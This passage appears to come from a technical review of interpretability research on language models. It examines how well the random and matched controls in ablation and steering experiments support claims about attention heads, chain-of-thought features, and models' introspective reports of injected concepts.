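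A head may help choose the operation even if its signal fails to transfer. The subtraction prompt still contains the word "before", and the other heads still read it, so a real addition signal from one head might not be enough to change the answer. Quirke checked whether the method could detect a signal known to exist. Adding a known task vector to prompts that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, an added vector overrode the prompt in 94% of cases, compared with at most 33% for random vectors, but only one of three training runs produced a model with a signal suitable for this test.

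Showing that a component carries a particular decision requires a transfer test with at least two controls, one where the prompts share the operation and one where they share the answer. It also requires a positive control similar enough to the experiment that a failure would be informative. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls for only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and no positive control matched the main attention-head experiment.

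Quirke also tried steering Qwen between addition and subtraction in expressions such as (a + b) × c. The direction clearly distinguished the two operations, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 10.9%. The evidence is weaker for one of the two changes, because the added vector hardly affected the model's output.

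## What have controlled interventions shown about larger language models?

Experiments on larger models often remove dozens or hundreds of components at once. This makes a fair random control harder to build, because there may not be enough similar components left to remove instead.

### A community of copying heads

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used models' weights to look for groups of attention heads that are well placed to exchange information. If W is the matrix with which one head writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix with which a later head reads from it, the strength of the possible connection is

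C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head reads strongly along the directions in which the earlier head writes. For randomly oriented heads, C² averages 1/d in d dimensions. Wang kept the pairs of heads with unusually high values, then used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities with many connections inside them.

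One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contained all five of the model's main induction heads. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. To test this, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again. Its average loss fell by 12.40 nats, from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second.

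Mean ablation of all 30 heads removed 94.7% of this gain. Ablating five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%. Wang chose this community because it contained known induction heads, and ablating those alone removed 60.8% of the gain. The result for the other 25 heads is therefore more informative. Ablating them removed 72.9%, compared with a median of 2.8% for their own random controls.

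Most of that effect comes from redundancy. Ablating only the previous-token head (4, 11) destroyed 1.9% of the gain, and ablating only the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%. The control does not support the claim that those 24 matter more than other heads, because ablating one of the five random sets destroyed 36.1%.

Wang repeated the test in other models with two kinds of control. One matched the number of heads in each layer, and the other matched only the total number of heads and drew them all from outside the community.

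| Model | Heads in community | Gain destroyed by ablating community | Control with same number per layer | Control with same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
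| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

In Pythia-2.8B, removing the layer-matched control heads did nearly as much damage as removing the target community because half of the control heads belonged to that community. Each layer of this model has 32 heads. If 20 of them belong to the community, only 12 do not, so a control that removes 20 heads from that layer must include at least eight from the community. Wang's control had this problem in 17 layers, and 222 of its 443 heads came from the community. The 90.5% is therefore a poor measure of how much damage removing unrelated heads would do.

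The other control removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community and destroyed only 2.9% of the gain, so losing 43% of a model's heads isn't enough in itself to stop it from copying. But this control could draw heads from any layer. The overlap figures imply that the 17 crowded layers hold 383 of the community's heads and only 161 others, so nearly three-quarters of the heads available to the control were in the remaining 15 layers. The result therefore doesn't show whether copying depends on these particular heads or on having enough working heads in those 17 layers. Removing smaller subsets of the community would allow a layer-matched control without overlap, although redundancy might then hide the effect.

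In GPT-2 large, the problem is instead the size of the community. Removing a quarter of the model's heads did noticeable damage whichever heads they were, even though only 10 of the 184 heads in the layer-matched control came from the community. Ablating the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 small. The 108.5% figure means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.

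In GPT-Neo, ablating 32 random heads from outside the community destroyed 63.5% of the gain. Size doesn't explain this result, because GPT-Neo is about as large as GPT-2 small. Wang suggests that the model is unusually fragile, with 43% of the variance in its residual stream lying in one dimension, and does not count its result as evidence.

Wang also searched the residual stream for two directions that copying depends on. Removing them throughout the network destroyed 82 to 96% of the gain in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, while removing two random directions destroyed at most 3%. Removing the two directions of greatest variation, a stricter control than random directions, destroyed 42 to 89%.

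In GPT-2 small, removing Wang's directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, compared with 7.0 for removing the directions of greatest variation, so the damage from removing Wang's directions was much more specific to copying. In Pythia-2.8B, removing Wang's directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats. Removing two directions chosen only for how strongly they encode position raised it by 6.5 nats in the same model and destroyed slightly more of the gain (87.9% against 85.9%).

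### Receiver heads in a reasoning model

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Some of its attention heads, which they call receiver heads, focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider a previous step. To test whether these heads matter more than others, they ablated the ones with the most concentrated attention and measured accuracy on 32 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they ablated the same number of other heads in each layer.

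| Heads ablated, of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 heads, the gap of 9.6 percentage points between the two kinds was significant (p = 0.02), and it remained when Bogdan and colleagues excluded attempts that ran out of space before reaching an answer. However, ablating the control heads lowered accuracy 74% as much as ablating the other heads did. With 256 heads, the figure was 75%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

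When receiver heads made up more than half of a layer, there were also too few other heads to form this control, so the researchers used the heads with the least concentrated attention and let the two sets overlap. If 60% of a layer's heads were receivers, for example, a third of the control heads in that layer were receivers too. If receiver heads matter more than others, this overlap makes the measured gap too small. But the rest of the control in those layers was no longer random, and removing the heads with the most diffuse attention might have unusually little effect, which would make the gap too large.

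The p-value accounts for variation between the 32 problems but not between possible sets of control heads. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that receiver heads matter more than other heads in the same layers. It doesn't test whether they matter because they read planning sentences, since ablation removes everything a head does.

### Features shared with a chain of thought

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model's written reasoning involves the same internal features as an answer given without reasoning. They ran each question both ways and kept the questions where the two answers agreed. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the answer's position in both runs, then subtracted these shared features from the run without reasoning and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The study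 covered four datasets and five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

Two of the controls removed random features that were active only in the direct run. One aimed to match the number of features, and the other added features in random order until the removed vector was about as long as the original. Another comparison removed the strongest features in the direct run, whether or not they were shared. The table gives the average fall in probability across layers for three of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

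| Model and questions | Shared features | Random, same number | Random, same length | Strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, easy science | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy science | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The length-matched control reproduced 8% of the effect in the first row, 47% in the second and 39% in the third. Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the random controls as close to zero, which is roughly right only for the first row.

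Llama had too few features active only in the direct run to form a control set as large as the shared set. On the science questions, it averaged 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 of the others. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.1 shared features and 51.9 others, so the comparison in the first row is much fairer.

The last column makes the result harder to interpret, because removing the strongest features had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strong, whether or not the written reasoning uses them. Matching the total length doesn't rule out this explanation, since many weak features can add up to the same length as a few strong ones. A better test would match each shared feature with an unshared feature of similar strength, if enough such features exist.

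Another check subtracted features that were active only after the written reasoning. These features were inactive in the direct run, so by the study's formula, subtracting them removes nothing and should have exactly zero effect. The average measured effects ranged from 0.008 to 0.096, which suggests that the editing procedure itself disturbed the model slightly. This disturbance matters most for the small effects on mathematics.

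Some shared features also had little to do with the particular question. On logic questions, Llama had ten features that were active in both runs for more than 90% of the questions. Removing all the shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.20, but removing all except those ten lowered it by only 0.06. In the two Qwen models, keeping such features made no difference.

In a reverse test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with zero and restored only the shared features, which brought the probability of the answer back to roughly its original level. In Llama, the same number of random features restored 92 to 94% of it. But these features came from all those active in the direct run, about 70% of which were shared, so the random sets, like the layer-matched control in Pythia-2.8B, contained much of what they were meant to be compared with. In the Qwen models, where only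 about half the features were shared, random sets restored no more than 14%.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used steering to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal activity. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make the steering vector for a word, Lindsey recorded the activations for a request to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words.

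A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, claimed to detect an injected concept before mentioning the word for it, and identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

Lindsey also injected random vectors to check whether any disturbance would produce the same report. The model reported no injections until the random vectors were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test. At that length, it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. The length of the injected vector alone therefore does not explain the result for concept vectors.

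The figures of 20% and 9% measure different things, because a random vector has no correct name. Reversed concept vectors also have no obvious meaning, but when Lindsey injected them at strength 4, they produced reports about as often as ordinary concept vectors. The words the model gave for them, such as "mirror" and "home", followed no clear pattern. This suggests that a vector doesn't need a recognisable meaning to trigger a report.

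Injecting a vector might also make the model answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and the injections did not increase the number of "yes" answers.

Another experiment used vectors for other words as controls. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had intended this answer, the model usually called it an accident. Injecting the vector for "bread" into the earlier sentence made the model more likely to call the answer intentional. The model also called the answer an accident less often than when Lindsey injected the vector for a random other word. Injecting the "bread" vector after the forced answer had no similar effect.

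Lindsey made both word vectors the same way and injected them in the same place, so they differ mainly in whether the word matches the forced answer. This makes the vector for a non-matching word a stricter control than a random vector. However, the published comparison between models uses the layer and strength that gave the largest reduction for each model, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would on new trials.

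### Does detection depend on the concept?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's main test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen's answers claimed an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. For Llama, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model's answers claimed an injection when there was none.

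Of 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete things. If detection used the content of the injected vector, wrong guesses should tend to resemble the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change identification without changing detection as much. Placing the injected word in the model's earlier reply raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, but detection by at most 11.4. When they stopped steering before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the answer mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection was in a later layer. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The steering may therefore push the model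 towards the right word as it writes, after it has claimed to detect something.

Several of their controls kept the injected vector and changed the question. At many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injection as often as it said that it had received one itself. They therefore gave more weight to layers where its answers to the two questions differed. Even at one of those layers, under strong steering, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It also answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its "yes" rate for the original question was higher, but part of that rate seems to come from a bias towards agreeing with questions framed this way, which ordinary factual questions don't reveal.

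In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that the content of an injected vector matters. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking the model about it. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect such an injection, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Random noise of the same length as the concept vector produced almost no change.

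The model could also pick the injected concept from a list of nine far better than chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how much information, in bits, the model's choice gave about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and random guessing zero. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, while the main prompt gave 0.61 without the document and 1.05 with it. With the best prompt, the model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

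Choosing from a list doesn't prove that the model recognises the injection. Lederman and Mahowald point out that steering may make the concept's name more likely, so that the model chooses it without detecting anything. The control questions also leave some doubt. Injection barely changed the answers to easy factual questions, but for questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the shift for the question about injection.

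Detection could still not depend on content, even though random vectors have a weak effect. A general detector of unusual activity could respond to how much an injection disturbs later layers, and random vectors often disturb them less than structured vectors of the same length. A better test would use random directions matched to the concept vectors for off-target KL. If models reported those as often as concept vectors, the concept itself would probably not matter for detection.

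These results also vary between models. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B brought accuracy to 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B, but in Llama-3.3-70B it reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### The same tasks in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether the same kinds of attention head matter in three different models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each uses about a billion parameters per token, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it has more parameters in total (seven billion) and activates only some of them at a time. The four tasks were the Mary and John task, completing a date with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in.

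Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, mean-ablated them, and compared the result with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the random sets in brackets.

| Task and selected heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
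| Mary and John, S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Later year, task-specific heads | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Sequence, self-attending heads | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

Ablating name movers clearly reduced accuracy in OLMoE. In OLMo, the drop was within one standard deviation of the random average, and in Pythia accuracy rose slightly. The most important heads for the Mary and John task in Pythia attend to the previous token. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 82 points, but the equivalent edit raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. Across the 12 combinations of task and model, Xu found no two where the same kind of head was the most important and had a similar effect.

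Using ten random sets also changed some of the conclusions. Xu's first control for S-inhibition heads in OLMo ablated one random set, which raised accuracy by 5 points and made the selected heads look infinitely more important than random ones. Across ten random sets, ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points. Ablating the selected heads still lowered accuracy much more, but the first control had exaggerated the difference.

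The sequence task shows why a ratio between two averages can mislead. In Pythia, ablating the selected heads did 1.8 times as much damage as ablating random ones, but the 17-point difference is well within the spread of the random results. Xu notes that same-layer controls vary widely when the selected heads are in the first two layers, where almost any ablation can disrupt the processing of the input. In OLMo, ablating random heads reduced performance on this task by 57.5 points, which leaves little room for a larger effect from ablating the selected heads.

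Ablating S-inhibition heads in OLMoE cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy almost unchanged. The model usually still ranked the right name first, but by a much smaller margin.

The choice of prompts may also limit how well results generalize. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the correct name higher in only 57% of cases, far below the figure in the original study of the task.

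### What the controls matched and what they left free

| Study | What the control matched | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, same number per layer | Number of heads and their layers | Each head's usual contribution; overlap with large communities |
| Wang, same total | Number of heads | Layers and usual contribution |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Number of heads and their layers | Usual contribution; overlap in some late layers |
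| Wang and colleagues, same length | Length of the vector removed | Number and individual strength of the features |
| Lindsey, random vectors | Length, at four times the usual strength | Disturbance to later layers |
| Lindsey, other words | Layer, tokens and method of making the vector | How strongly each word's vector affects the model |
| Lederman and Mahowald, other questions | Injected vector, layer and strength | How readily the model says "yes" to each question |
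| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, random noise | Length | Disturbance to later layers |
| Xu | Number of heads and their layers | Usual contribution |

The three studies of attention heads compared selected heads with random sets matched in number and, in most cases, layer, but none matched how active the heads normally are. Xu reports that in models of about a billion parameters, 43 to 78% of heads attend mainly to the first token, as idle heads tend to do. A random set will therefore often contain many such heads, and a selected set can have a larger effect simply because more of its heads are active. Matching heads by how much their outputs vary on the test prompts would make the comparison stricter.
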